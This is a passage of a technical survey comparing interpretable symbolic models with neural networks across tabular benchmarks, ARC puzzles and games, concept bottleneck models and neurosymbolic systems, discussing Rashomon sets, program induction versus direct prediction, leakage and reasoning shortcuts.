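Pretrained models are the most accurate on some kinds of tables but not on others. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a set of 142 data sets that includes tables with up to a million training rows and tests on later dates or on unseen groups, such as a new hospital. Pretrained models led on small tables and on random splits, but boosted trees and tuned networks were better on unseen groups and on the largest tables. The Kumo model leads BeyondArena overall, but it is fourth on unseen groups and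 ninth on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. A comparison with a transparent model should therefore include a pretrained network, a tuned network and boosted trees, since any of them may be the best on a given problem.

### Why the gap might usually be small

Rudin explains small gaps by noise. The argument starts from the fact that when outcomes are partly random, even a perfect understanding of the problem leaves many errors, and a slightly wrong model does hardly any worse. Suppose each label is wrong with probability ρ, and a model disagrees with the true concept on a share q of cases. Where it agrees, it mismatches the recorded label with probability ρ, and where it disagrees, with probability 1 − ρ. Its error is therefore

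(1 − q)ρ + q(1 − ρ) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)q.

Without noise, misjudging an eighth of the cases costs 12.5 percentage points. When 40% of labels are wrong, it costs only 2.5.

More models then come within a small margin of the best, so the Rashomon set grows. Semenova, Rudin and Parr measure its size by the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that belong to the set. For classes with infinitely many models, they compare volumes instead of counts.

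This ratio can rise quickly, as the forager's mushrooms show. Three yes/no features give eight kinds of mushroom and 256 possible models. Suppose all eight kinds are equally common, the forager throws away those with a red cap and no ring, and the margin is five percentage points. Eight of the 256 models use at most one test: "keep everything", "throw everything away", and one rule for each value of each feature.

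| Wrong labels | Cost of misjudging one kind | Models within five points of the best | Rashomon ratio | Of these, models with at most one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 points | 1 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 30% | 5 points | 9 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 40% | 2.5 points | 37 | 14.5% | 3 |
| 45% | 1.25 points | 163 | 63.7% | 5 |

At 40% noise, the best model is right 60% of the time, and the rule "throw away red caps" is right 55%. If simple models are spread roughly at random among the others, a large Rashomon set (the models nearly as accurate as the best one) will probably contain some. If it does, requiring a simple model reduces accuracy only slightly.

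*Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (INFORMS, 2026) summarises a keynote in which Rudin restated the argument and added a step about limited data. Noise makes estimates of a model's accuracy less reliable. With 200 cases, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.7 points for one that is right 99% of the time. Complex models then overfit, so researchers switch to simpler classes, in which a larger share of the models is good. In the mushroom example with 40% noise, 14.5% of all models are within the margin, compared with three of the eight models (37.5%) that have at most one test.

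Rudin gave the example of a public competition on loan defaults, in which participants had to build a black box for credit data from the scoring company FICO and then explain it. Rudin's team instead built scoring systems that fit on one slide and performed as well as the black boxes. In another project, to decide which New York manholes to repair, replacing black boxes with interpretable models improved accuracy, partly because engineers could spot mistakes. Both cases support the argument, but Rudin chose them to illustrate it, so they don't show how often it holds.

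The study of 90 data sets is a less selective test. The researchers looked for properties of the data that correlated with the size of the gap. The gap tended to be smaller when more of the recorded information was irrelevant, which was their measure of noise, and larger when a straight line could not separate the two classes. Both patterns fit Rudin's account, but they are only correlations, and the researchers tried many properties.

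### Where the argument is weakest

A large Rashomon set makes a simple, accurate model likely only if simple models are well spread among the rest. Suppose the forager throws away mushrooms with a red cap or a ring but not both, and 40% of labels are again wrong. The set still contains 37 of the 256 models, a ratio of 14.5%. But it contains none of the eight models with at most one test, because each disagrees with the concept on half of the mushrooms and is right only 50% of the time, ten points below the best model.

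The formal version of Semenova, Rudin and Parr's argument therefore also requires, roughly, that every model in the large class behave much like some simple model, and that the Rashomon set be large enough to include the models close to a good one. Very simple models fail this condition when features matter only in combination. A tree with four leaves would be enough here, so the result also depends on which models count as simple.

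The argument does not imply that an accurate concept will be short when a problem is nearly deterministic. Without noise, the Rashomon set for the mushrooms contains only the true concept, which happens to be short. On Holte's chess data, which are nearly deterministic, the one-feature rule was more than 30 percentage points less accurate than the tree.

Current benchmarks contain few problems of this type. BeyondArena excludes data generated by a deterministic function, and Billa and colleagues removed synthetic data sets, many of which come from exact equations in physics. These exclusions are reasonable because such data are unlike most practical problems and can favour particular methods. But they mean that average gaps on these benchmarks mostly describe the noisy problems on which Rudin's argument is strongest.

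Noise also depends on which attributes people record. If the forager also goes by smell, adding a column for it could shrink the Rashomon set and open an accuracy gap between simple and complex models. So a simple model that does well on the current attributes may not match complex ones once more attributes are added.

The number of examples matters too. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy's inequality implies that restricting a learner to simple models can never improve the best available model, but can reduce overfitting when there are few examples.

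The mushrooms with 40% noise and the original concept illustrate both effects. Allowing at most one test lowers the best possible accuracy from 60% to 55%, but it also tightens the Occam bound for noisy data. With 100 examples and 95% confidence, error on new cases can exceed training error by up to 21 points for the full class of 256 models and 16 points for the eight simple ones. This five-point improvement in the bound roughly offsets the five-point loss in accuracy. With 10,000 examples, the bounds are 2.1 and 1.6 points, so the improvement shrinks to half a point while the loss stays at five. These are worst-case limits, and a real learner would usually do better than either, but they show why a simple model may be more accurate than a complex one when trained on a small sample and less accurate when trained on a large one.

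Pretraining gives learners a way to avoid overfitting on small, noisy tables without being restricted to simple models. A network pretrained on millions of artificial tables favours some patterns over others before it is given any real data. On TabArena's 36 smallest data sets, TabPFN-3 was 253 Elo points ahead of the best boosted trees in June 2026, compared with roughly 240 points overall. So the claim that complex models generalise poorly on noisy data does not hold for pretrained networks of this kind.

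These results don't rule out a small tree or rule list that comes within a point of the pretrained network on many of the same tables. To find out, researchers would need to run an exact search for such models on each table, using the same splits. Rudin's group has built programs that list all the near-optimal trees for a data set, so on smaller tables researchers could count the simple, accurate models instead of estimating how likely they are.

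## What comparisons show when examples are few

Most tables in those benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of rows, but people can often learn a concept from a handful of examples, or just one. With so few, a learner depends heavily on its inductive bias. A symbolic learner has a bias built into its description language, while a neural learner can acquire one by first training on thousands of related problems. Comparisons on small samples therefore test where a learner's bias comes from as well as whether it produces a rule.

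### Handwritten characters

The best-known early result favoured explicit programs. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a handwritten character as a short program for drawing it. The program lists the strokes, their parts and how the strokes connect, and allows for variation between drawings of the same character. The method, Bayesian program learning, is a form of program induction, which infers an explicit program that explains the examples and then runs it on new cases.

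Given one image of an unfamiliar character, the system searches for programs that could have drawn it. It then compares a second image with the first, roughly by computing

P(second image | first image) ≈ Σ wᵢ · P(second image | program i),

where wᵢ is the probability of program i given the first image. The score is high if a plausible program for the first image could also have drawn the second.

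In the main test, the learner saw one image of each of 20 new characters from the same alphabet and had to match another drawing to one of them. Bayesian program learning was wrong 3.3% of the time, and people were wrong 4.5% of the time. The best neural network in the comparison had an error rate of 8.0%, and a more ordinary one had an error rate of 13.5%.

But the two sides did not have the same information. Bayesian program learning was trained on recordings of pen strokes from other alphabets, while the networks received only finished images. Its designers had also built in the fact that characters consist of strokes. Two years later, *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (Shyam, Gupta and Dukkipati, 2017) reported an error of 1.5% for a network that used only pixels. A learner can therefore do very well on this test without an explicit program. A drawing program is still useful for other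 tasks, such as producing new examples of a character, and human judges could barely tell Bayesian program learning's drawings from people's.

### Networks that learn to favour rules

A network can also learn a bias towards rules by training on problems that follow rules. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a network on about 100,000 small problems, each with its own invented language. In one language, "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue circle and "lug fep" means three blue circles. From these examples, a person can infer that "fep" means "three times" and that "dax fep" means three red circles.

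At test time the network was given the examples for a new language and answered without changing its weights. It was right about 82% of the time, compared with about 81% for people. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, but the researchers had included mistakes of those kinds in its training answers. On other benchmarks it failed when the answers were longer, or the sentences more complex in structure, than those it was trained on, which would not have been a problem for a system that had learned the actual grammar.

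Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, trained a network to learn new concepts from examples. They drew the training concepts from a symbolic model that assigns higher probability to concepts with short logical formulas, and generated examples of each. The trained network's answers closely matched those of people in earlier experiments on logical concepts. Training gave the network a preference for short formulas, but the network does not output formulas, so the preference does not help a reader see what it has learned.

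Symbolic learners have improved too, mainly in how they search. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains human rule learning*, Rule and colleagues (2024) used 100 rules for transforming lists of numbers. Ordinary program search builds a candidate rule piece by piece, which quickly becomes impractical as rules get longer. Their learner instead searches over metaprograms, which are programs that revise other programs. For example, it might start from a program that stores the examples and then replace a repeated part with a variable. This approach matched human learning better than the alternatives and needed orders of magnitude less search. Because the tasks were built from rules, an accurate rule always existed, so the result concerns whether a learner can find it.

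### One network used in two ways

None of these studies compares stating a rule with not stating one while holding everything else fixed. The closest comparison uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver must work out the transformation and produce the right output for a new input, cell by cell. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red.

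People find many of these puzzles easy. Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and flexible*, gave 40 of them to 95 people, who solved 83.8% on average within three attempts and took about three minutes per puzzle. The winning program from the first public competition, which searched through combinations of hand-written operations, solved 57.5% of the same puzzles. Participants also described the transformations, using about 20 words on average, and did worse on puzzles that needed longer descriptions.

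Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained two copies of the same language model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. One copy learned to write a Python program for the transformation. The other learned direct prediction, which means answering the new case without stating a rule and which the literature calls transduction. Each copy saw the examples and the new input, and training minimised the average of one of these losses:

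program induction: −log P(reference program | examples, new input)

direct prediction: −log P(correct output grid | examples, new input)

The loss is 0.69 if the network assigns the right text a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it assigns 1%. The two objectives differ only in the text the network has to produce. The first is oddly strict because it gives no credit for an equally correct program that is worded differently from the target program.

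To create training problems, the researchers wrote Python solutions to 100 ARC puzzles, and later to 160. Each solution came with an English description and a second program that generates suitable inputs. Another language model recombined these into as many as 400,000 new problems. Every training problem therefore had a correct program, including those the direct predictor learned from.

At test time, the induction model writes many programs for a puzzle, and a filter keeps a program f only if f(x) = y for every example pair. Suppose one program for the blue-and-red puzzle colours the rightmost shape red. It gets the first two of the three examples right, because the least common shape happens to be rightmost in both, but it fails the third, so the filter removes it. The remaining programs then run on the new input and vote on the answer.

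Direct prediction cannot use this filter because it produces only an answer to the new case, with no program to run on the examples. But it always gives an answer, while program induction sometimes finds no program that fits. Li and colleagues therefore combined them, using a surviving program if there was one and the direct prediction otherwise. The table shows how many of 400 public puzzles each version solved in two attempts.

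| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Program induction, 20,000 programs per puzzle | 38.0% |
| Direct prediction | 29.1% |
| Direct prediction with reranking | 35.25% |
| Direct prediction with test-time training | 39.25% |
| Direct prediction with both | 43.0% |
| Program induction and direct prediction combined | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

Test-time training uses each puzzle's own examples to adjust the network's weights before the network answers. Reranking presents the puzzle in several altered forms and picks the answer that is most probable across them. With both techniques, direct prediction overtook program induction.

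The combined score shows how different the two methods are. Program induction solved 152 puzzles, direct prediction solved 172, and the combination solved 227. Since the combination can solve a puzzle only if at least one method does, both methods solved at most 97 of the same puzzles. At least 55 were solved only by program induction, and at least 75 only by direct prediction. Chance differences between two trained networks cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained many networks from different random starting points, networks tended to solve the same puzzles only if they used the same method.

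A program that fits the examples can still be wrong. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, about 9% of the programs that passed the filter gave the wrong answer to the new case. In about half of the puzzles where this happened, most of the surviving programs were right, so a majority vote would have given the right answer. With three examples, the Occam bound gives no guarantee for a language as large as Python. But each example is a grid of up to 900 cells, which a wrong program rarely reproduces by accident.

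### What reverses the ranking

The final scores are not quite a fair comparison of program induction and direct prediction, because the largest training set included 100,000 extra problems that only the direct predictor used. When both were trained on a smaller set without those problems, program induction solved 30.5% of the puzzles with 10,000 programs per puzzle, while direct prediction solved 19.25% without test-time training and 29.75% with it. The quality of the training problems also affected which method did better. Direct prediction led by 13.5% to 11.1% when a cheap language model wrote the problem descriptions, but program induction led by 18.8% to 15.25% when a stronger one wrote them.

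The largest reversal came from limiting computation. The full system exceeded the computing limit of the competition's private test, so Li and colleagues dropped test-time training, cut the number of programs from 20,000 to a few hundred and had the direct predictor consider fewer candidate answers. Program induction then solved 4% of the private puzzles, direct prediction 18% and the combination 19%. The ranking also flipped on the public puzzles, where program induction fell from 38% to 14% and direct prediction still solved 32.25%, so any extra difficulty in the private puzzles would not fully explain the reversal.

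Program induction depends so heavily on the budget because it needs only one good program among many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of B attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴮ.

Suppose one in 5,000 of the programs a learner tries is correct. The chance of finding a correct one is about 7% with 350 attempts and 98% with 20,000. A comparison that allows few attempts can therefore show a large accuracy gap on puzzles for which the same learner would have found a correct program with more attempts.

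The organisers of the ARC competition also concluded that a score now depends on a method's budget as well as the method itself (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC Prize 2024*). They estimated that a program-writing approach from 2024 could reach 85% if it tried about 100 million programs per puzzle. The best entries that used only program induction or only direct prediction each scored around 40% on the original puzzles. All the top entries combined the two, and the highest score was 55.5%.

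Which method works better also depends on the concept. On a separate set of puzzles that each illustrate a single idea, Li and colleagues found that written code was best for counting, while direct prediction was better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. One line of Python can count cells, but a rule for when a ragged shape looks horizontal is much harder to write. Direct prediction did well on these puzzles in general, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is because single ideas don't require combining several operations, which is the main strength of code.

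These results concern symbolic form and do not show whether the programs are transparent. A 30-line program with sensible names is probably readable, but the experiment did not test whether people could read one. ARC also suits programs better than most problems do. A person designed each puzzle around a rule, so an accurate symbolic model almost certainly exists, as it did for the hidden rule lists in the experiment on handwritten digits. When program induction fails to solve a puzzle, it is therefore nearly always because the search did not find an accurate program.

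### Later ARC results

In 2025 the organisers released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that often require several dependent steps. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, using test-time training and large amounts of synthetic data. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe a method they call a refinement loop, which was common among the strong entries. The system proposes a solution, tests it on the puzzle's examples and uses the result to improve the next attempt. The solution may be Python code, instructions in English or the weights of a network.

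ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two entries from September 2025 that used similar loops, one to improve Python programs and the other to improve English instructions. On a partly private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the Python system solved 26.0% for $476 and the English system solved 29.4% for $3,648. A Python program gives the same result every time it runs on the same grid. English instructions are easier for most people to read, but a language model has to interpret them, so a reader cannot be sure what they will do to a new grid.

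Some small networks did well on the original puzzles without writing any rule. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million weights and repeatedly revises its answer, solved 45% of the original puzzles but only 8% of the harder set. CompressARC has 76,000 weights and no earlier training. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and looks for the most compact description of the puzzle that its network can encode. It solved 20% of a public set of the original puzzles. Compression favors simple solutions, as program search does, but the result is still a set of weights.

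Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, reviewed 82 approaches and report that symbolic, neural and mixed methods all score two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on the original puzzles. They conclude that combining operations is difficult for every kind of method. In their own figures, however, the Tiny Recursive Model's score fell more than fivefold, while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think's fell only from about 96% to 84.6%. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the smaller falls to heavy spending on computation.

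Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that by the end of 2026 four teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the harder set, using systems that run offline. The best score was 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier. Faisal credits both symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, so these scores do not show which matters more.

High scores may also partly reflect familiarity with the format. Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or its colours. In its reasoning, the model still used the correct ARC colour for each number, which suggests that it had seen a lot of ARC data. This familiarity could help a model write programs as well as predict answers, so it does not clearly favour either approach.

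### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. The score depends on whether the player finishes and on how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model wrote itself compact symbolic notes as it played, recording where the objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. In one note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. When testers let the model run code, it built a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a path finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened.

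The organisers tested the model in two set-ups. In the standard one, it could carry only the visible notes it chose to keep from one step to the next. In the other, the system also preserved the model's internal reasoning state, which the testers could not see. The table shows the scores at four levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Visible notes only | Opaque state kept |
|---|---|---|
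| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Keeping the opaque state added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, and it was also cheaper at every effort level. One could read this as the disadvantage of forcing a model to rely on an account that people can inspect.

The comparison is suggestive, but it is not a clean test of whether readable representations reduce performance. The second set-up also compacted long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. Some or all of the gain may have come from keeping more information or organising it better, whatever its form. The hidden state is opaque in that the testers had no access to it, but part of it may be ordinary, readable text. Poor notes are another possible cause, since a model that chooses what to write down may leave out something it needs later.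 A clean test would give both versions the same context management and amount of memory, and vary only whether people could read what the model kept.

Other results show that an explicit model can be enough to do well on games of this kind. On the ARC Prize community leaderboard, three agents score between 99% and 100% on the public games. Two of them write an executable model of each game, and one of these, which builds and checks its model in Python, has a reported score of 99.0% at a cost of $400. The third requires every proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history of the game before it takes any more actions, which is the same filter used in the grid puzzles. The agents' developers reported these scores themselves, and anyone can practice on the public games. Writing a model also doesn't guarantee success, as other agents that write one have reported scores as low as 19.8%. Still,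 the best agents' results make it unlikely that visible form alone accounts for the 36 points.

### Errors that short programs reproduce

If people solve ARC puzzles by inferring something like a program, their wrong answers should often come from programs that are nearly right. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tested this on 7,402 wrong answers, after removing apparent slips and copied grids. For each wrong answer, a language model received a correct program for the puzzle and proposed changes to at most two, four or eight lines. The researchers ran each changed program and kept it only if its output matched the person's answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells on larger grids.

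This reproduced 49.1% of the human errors, with an average of about three edited lines. On half of the puzzles, the researchers also tried every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million in all. These changes reproduced only 25.8% of the human errors on that half.

The programs that reproduced errors were shorter than the correct ones. The editing method tends to shorten programs anyway, so LeGris and colleagues also applied it to correct answers as a control. The error programs were a further 14 percentage points shorter than the control on one half of the puzzles and 21 points on the other. About a fifth of the reproduced errors came from programs that fit some of the examples but not all. In the blue-and-red puzzle, the most common wrong answer matches a program that picks the rightmost shape. This error applies the right operation to the wrong property, which was the most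 common kind of error overall, at 45%. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people often settle for a rule that is good enough without checking it against every example.

They then applied the same method to two language models. It reproduced 51.5% of Qwen3.5-27B's errors and 54.4% to 62.8% of GPT-OSS-120B's, depending on how much the model reasoned. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned less, the programs behind its errors were simpler. But people and models failed on mostly different puzzles, and a classifier could tell their errors apart somewhat better than chance.

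It is hard to conclude that people have programs in their heads, because the same search works at least as well on neural networks as on people, and the networks did not have to write a program to answer. A program that reproduces a wrong grid shows that the error is regular enough to state as a rule, but not that anyone followed that rule. Several programs often produce the same grid, and in a test on artificial errors with known sources, the method recovered the exact program only about two-thirds of the time. It would also help to know how often the search can reproduce an arbitrary wrong grid. About half of the errors remain unexplained, perhaps because they need more edits or because no coherent rule produced them.

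When used to describe an opaque model, the method resembles extracting rules from a network, but each program has to agree with the model on only one new case. Checking whether the program also predicts the model's answers to further inputs for the same puzzle would test fidelity better.

### Whether exact generalisation needs an explicit rule

Some researchers think that networks without explicit rules face a limit that more training cannot remove. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a model generalises outside its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. On this view, a fitted approximation is reliable only where the training examples kept it accurate.

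Their simplest case is a network that learns x² from values between −3 and 3. The output of a common type of network is a graph made of straight pieces, and beyond the last example it continues the last piece. If that piece has the slope of the curve at 3, the network predicts about 6x − 9. At x = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 30 it gives 171 instead of 900. A learner that has found the formula x² is right everywhere. But the same kind of network can learn |x| and extend it correctly without limit, because |x| consists of two straight pieces.

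The second part of the argument concerns combining steps. If step k adds an error of at most εₖ and each later step j can magnify an incoming error by a factor of at most Lⱼ, the total error after n steps is at most

Σₖ εₖ · Lₖ₊₁ · Lₖ₊₂ · … · Lₙ.

If each of 20 steps adds an error of 0.0001 and can double the error carried into it, the total error can reach about 105. Exact steps add no error, however many there are. Rocha and colleagues see this effect in the results of Li and colleagues, where programs did better at precise calculation and at combining concepts, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements.

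That pattern fits the argument but has other possible explanations. The induction model could make 20,000 attempts and discard those that failed on the examples, while the direct predictor had no such check. Also, each cell in an ARC answer has one of ten colours, so if a network settles on a definite colour after each step, errors too small to change the colour disappear. The bound gives the worst case, and the error may stay far below it if the network keeps rounding to the right value.

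Rocha and colleagues also trained networks on the function sin(x² + y²), using points between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre, and tested them out to 4 units. On test points where the function repeats values it took in the training region, a group of six networks had an average error of 4.43, although the function only ranges from −1 to 1. A search over formulas recovered the exact function, with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶. This shows that a correct formula can greatly improve accuracy far from the training data. But the search could use sine as a building block, and the researchers chose a function with a short formula. When they removed sine, the search returned a wrong formula.

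Rocha and colleagues also accept that a network of numbers with the right structure can compute exactly without a readable rule, so they are not claiming that only explicit rules generalise exactly. An exact model therefore need not be transparent. They also allow a network to propose candidate programs, as in the ARC experiment, because the program alone then produces the answer. An explicit rule can still be wrong, as some programs that passed the ARC filter were, but its errors are consistent, which at least makes the fault easier to find.

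Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem. High accuracy alone would not refute it, because the counterexample they ask for is a fitted network that agrees exactly with the true process, even on inputs chosen to make it fail. The networks that do well without rules, such as the direct predictor, the Tiny Recursive Model and Lake and Baroni's network, do not meet that standard, but they show that a network can solve many new problems from a few examples without meeting it.

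The result of a comparison depends on how far the test cases are from the training cases. Lake and Baroni's network was as accurate as people on new languages like those it had practised on, but it failed on longer answers. A random test set would have shown only the first result. To find the second, a researcher has to keep the concept fixed and make the test cases longer, larger or more deeply nested than any in training. A correct program should remain accurate on these cases, and the point where a network's accuracy starts to fall shows how far its approximation can be trusted.

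## What comparisons show on images and text

The puzzles and tables in the earlier comparisons had cells or named columns that a rule could refer to. Photographs are harder for a symbolic learner to use. A colour photo of a bird, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, is a list of 150,528 brightness values, none of which describes the bird. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) points out that any two columns of a table can be swapped without losing information, whereas pixels and words have an order and neighbours.

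Decision trees test one input at a time, which suits tables with named columns but not pixels. A tree might learn that a certain pixel is red whenever the photo shows a cardinal, but the test fails if the bird is slightly further left. In text, a rule that checks for the word "good" misclassifies "not good". A tree that covered every position or phrasing would be far too large to follow.

A symbolic learner can't start until something, usually a neural network, turns the pixels or words into symbols. Accuracy can suffer if this translation loses information that the label depends on, or if the rule applied to the symbols is too simple. Even when neither happens, the model still contains a network whose workings nobody can follow.

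### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a network layer whose units stand for named concepts, and every prediction must pass through it. The model has two stages:

concepts = g(input)

label = f(concepts)

The first stage, g, is usually a large network that learns from examples whose concepts people have labelled. The second stage, f, can be as simple as a weighted sum. Suppose a model has to tell scarlet tanagers from northern cardinals, and g scores each photo from 0 to 1 on three concepts. The second stage might compute

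tanager = 2 × (red body) + 3 × (black wings) − 3 × (crest)

cardinal = 2 × (red body) − 3 × (black wings) + 3 × (crest)

and choose the bird with the higher total. For a tanager half hidden by leaves, g might give 0.8 for the red body, 0.2 for black wings and 0.6 for a crest, because one of the leaves looks like a crest. The totals are then 0.4 for the tanager and 2.8 for the cardinal, so the model is wrong. A birdwatcher who reads the scores can correct the wings to 1 and the crest to 0, which changes the totals to 4.6 and −1.4. An ordinary network offers no such place to step in. But the birdwatcher still cannot see why g took a leaf for a crest.

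Koh and colleagues named this design in 2020 and tested it on photos of 200 bird species with 112 labelled concepts. An ordinary network identified the species in about 82.5% of the test photos. A bottleneck model reached about 80% when its two stages were trained together and about 76% when they were trained separately. When grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck models made slightly smaller errors than the ordinary network. In both tests, the bottleneck models also learned from concept labels that the ordinary network did not receive.

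The loss on the bird photos has a simple possible cause. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, express it as an inequality:

I(label; prediction) ≤ I(label; concepts) ≤ I(label; input),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If two species agree on all 112 concepts, a strict bottleneck model has to guess between them, even when the photo shows a clear difference. More training would not help, but another concept might.

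A bottleneck model can get around this limit through leakage, where concept scores carry information their names don't cover. When both stages learn together, training rewards anything that improves label prediction. Suppose two species both have black wings, and the model learns to score one at 0.91 and the other at 0.97. A reader sees "black wings" for both, but the second stage can use the difference in scores to tell them apart. A little leakage is enough to matter, because eight yes/no values can distinguish 256 species and the bird model has 112 scores with many decimals each.

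One way to prevent this is to train the second stage on the true yes/no concepts, so it cannot learn what a value like 0.91 stands for. The separately trained model with 76% accuracy learned this way, and its gap to the ordinary network is about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the model whose stages learned together. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because joint training also lets the first stage focus on the concepts that matter most for the label. Still, the 2.5-point gap probably understates the accuracy lost when concepts mean only what their names describe.

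Labelling concepts is expensive, so some newer bottleneck models get their labels from a pretrained network that links images with words. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, warn that such models may inherit the pretrained network's mistakes about meaning. Barbiero and colleagues found such mistakes with the concept "red". They tinted copies of a handwritten digit with increasing amounts of red and checked whether three pretrained models ranked them correctly by redness. All three deviated significantly from the true order, and two sometimes changed their answer when the two pictures swapped positions.

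The model with the most errors had the information it needed. When the researchers used its internal representation to match each picture to the most similar one in a row of reference pictures, the resulting order was perfect. The problem was that the word "red" was poorly connected to what the network had stored. This is Wentworth's point about labels in a new setting.

The second stage may be the easier one to make readable, as the partially interpretable tree for bird photos suggested.

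### Right answers from wrong symbols

Neurosymbolic systems combine a network with explicit logic. Many of them have the same two stages as a bottleneck model, but the second stage is a set of rules that people write in advance. The network often learns only from the final labels, which saves people the work of labelling concepts. However, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that such a system can learn a reasoning shortcut, where it reaches the right label through concepts that do not match their names.

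Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network reports "red light" whenever it sees either one, and never reports a pedestrian. The table shows what happens in the four possible scenes. The last column adds a second rule for emergencies, when the car may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

| Scene | Network reports | Normal decision | Emergency decision |
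|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | nothing | go (right) | go (right) |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop (right) | go (wrong) |
| Red light | red light | stop (right) | go (right) |
| Both | red light | stop (right) | go (wrong) |

Under the first rule the system has perfect accuracy, so no test set of normal decisions could reveal the fault. The network has to report nothing on an empty road, but in each of the other three scenes it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, and the car will stop. There are therefore 3³ = 27 ways of reading the scenes with perfect accuracy, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

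Training on emergency decisions as well would leave four of the 27 readings, three of them mistaken. The network would then have to recognise pedestrians correctly, but it could still be wrong about the light whenever a pedestrian is present. To rule out the mistaken readings, people would have to label the light in those scenes or write a rule that depends on it.

Marra and colleagues give a more extreme case. A network receives three pictures of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by labeling every picture as 0.

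Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the range of training examples, the functions the network can learn and the loss that training minimises. Changing the architecture alone does not prevent them. A symbolic model can therefore match an opaque network's label accuracy and still give false explanations. In the car example, the model's readable logic would give a red light as the reason for stopping when the real reason was a pedestrian. Researchers therefore need some examples with labelled concepts, at least in the test set, and should report concept accuracy as well as label accuracy.

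### One kind of tree, two learners

Most comparisons on images change both the form of the model and the learning method. Wang, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomic Networks*, kept the form the same. Both learners build a tree of categories in which an image passes from broad groups to narrower ones. The symbolic learner extends Cobweb, a program from 1987. At each node, it stores the mean and variance of every pixel over the images sorted there. It processes one image at a time and may add it to an existing node, create a new node, merge two nodes or split one. The neural learner puts a weighted unit at every branch and adjusts all the units by gradient descent.

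A formula turns the symbolic tree into a neural one. For a single pixel with brightness x, and with equal numbers of images on both sides, the branch becomes a unit that sends an image left when wx + b is above zero, where

w = (μ₁ − μ₂) / σ²

b = (μ₂² − μ₁²) / (2σ²).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightness on the left and on the right, and σ² is the variance. With means of 0.8 and 0.2 and a variance of 0.04, w is 15 and b is −7.5, so images go left when the pixel is brighter than 0.5. Means of 0.9 and 0.1 with a variance of about 0.053 give the same unit, so the weights don't determine what a typical image on each side looks like. To translate a neural tree back, Wang and colleagues have to sort the data through it and recompute the averages.

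They tested both learners on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photos of everyday objects, each with ten categories.

| | Digits | Clothing | Colour photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic: accuracy | 96.4% | 84.0% | 33.7% |
| Neural: accuracy | 96.3% | 86.7% | 38.0% |
| Symbolic: training time | 86 s | 89 s | 234 s |
| Neural: training time | 133 s | 131 s | 169 s |

On all three collections, the symbolic learner was more accurate when examples were few. With all the examples, the neural learner was more accurate on clothing and colour photos. The neural learner trained faster only on the colour photos, which have 3,072 values each, compared with 784 for images in the other two collections. But it ran on a graphics processor, while the symbolic learner ran on a single CPU core, so the difference in training times reflects the hardware as well as the method. Wang and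 colleagues found the symbolic learner hard to move to a graphics processor because it makes discrete choices, such as which branch to follow.

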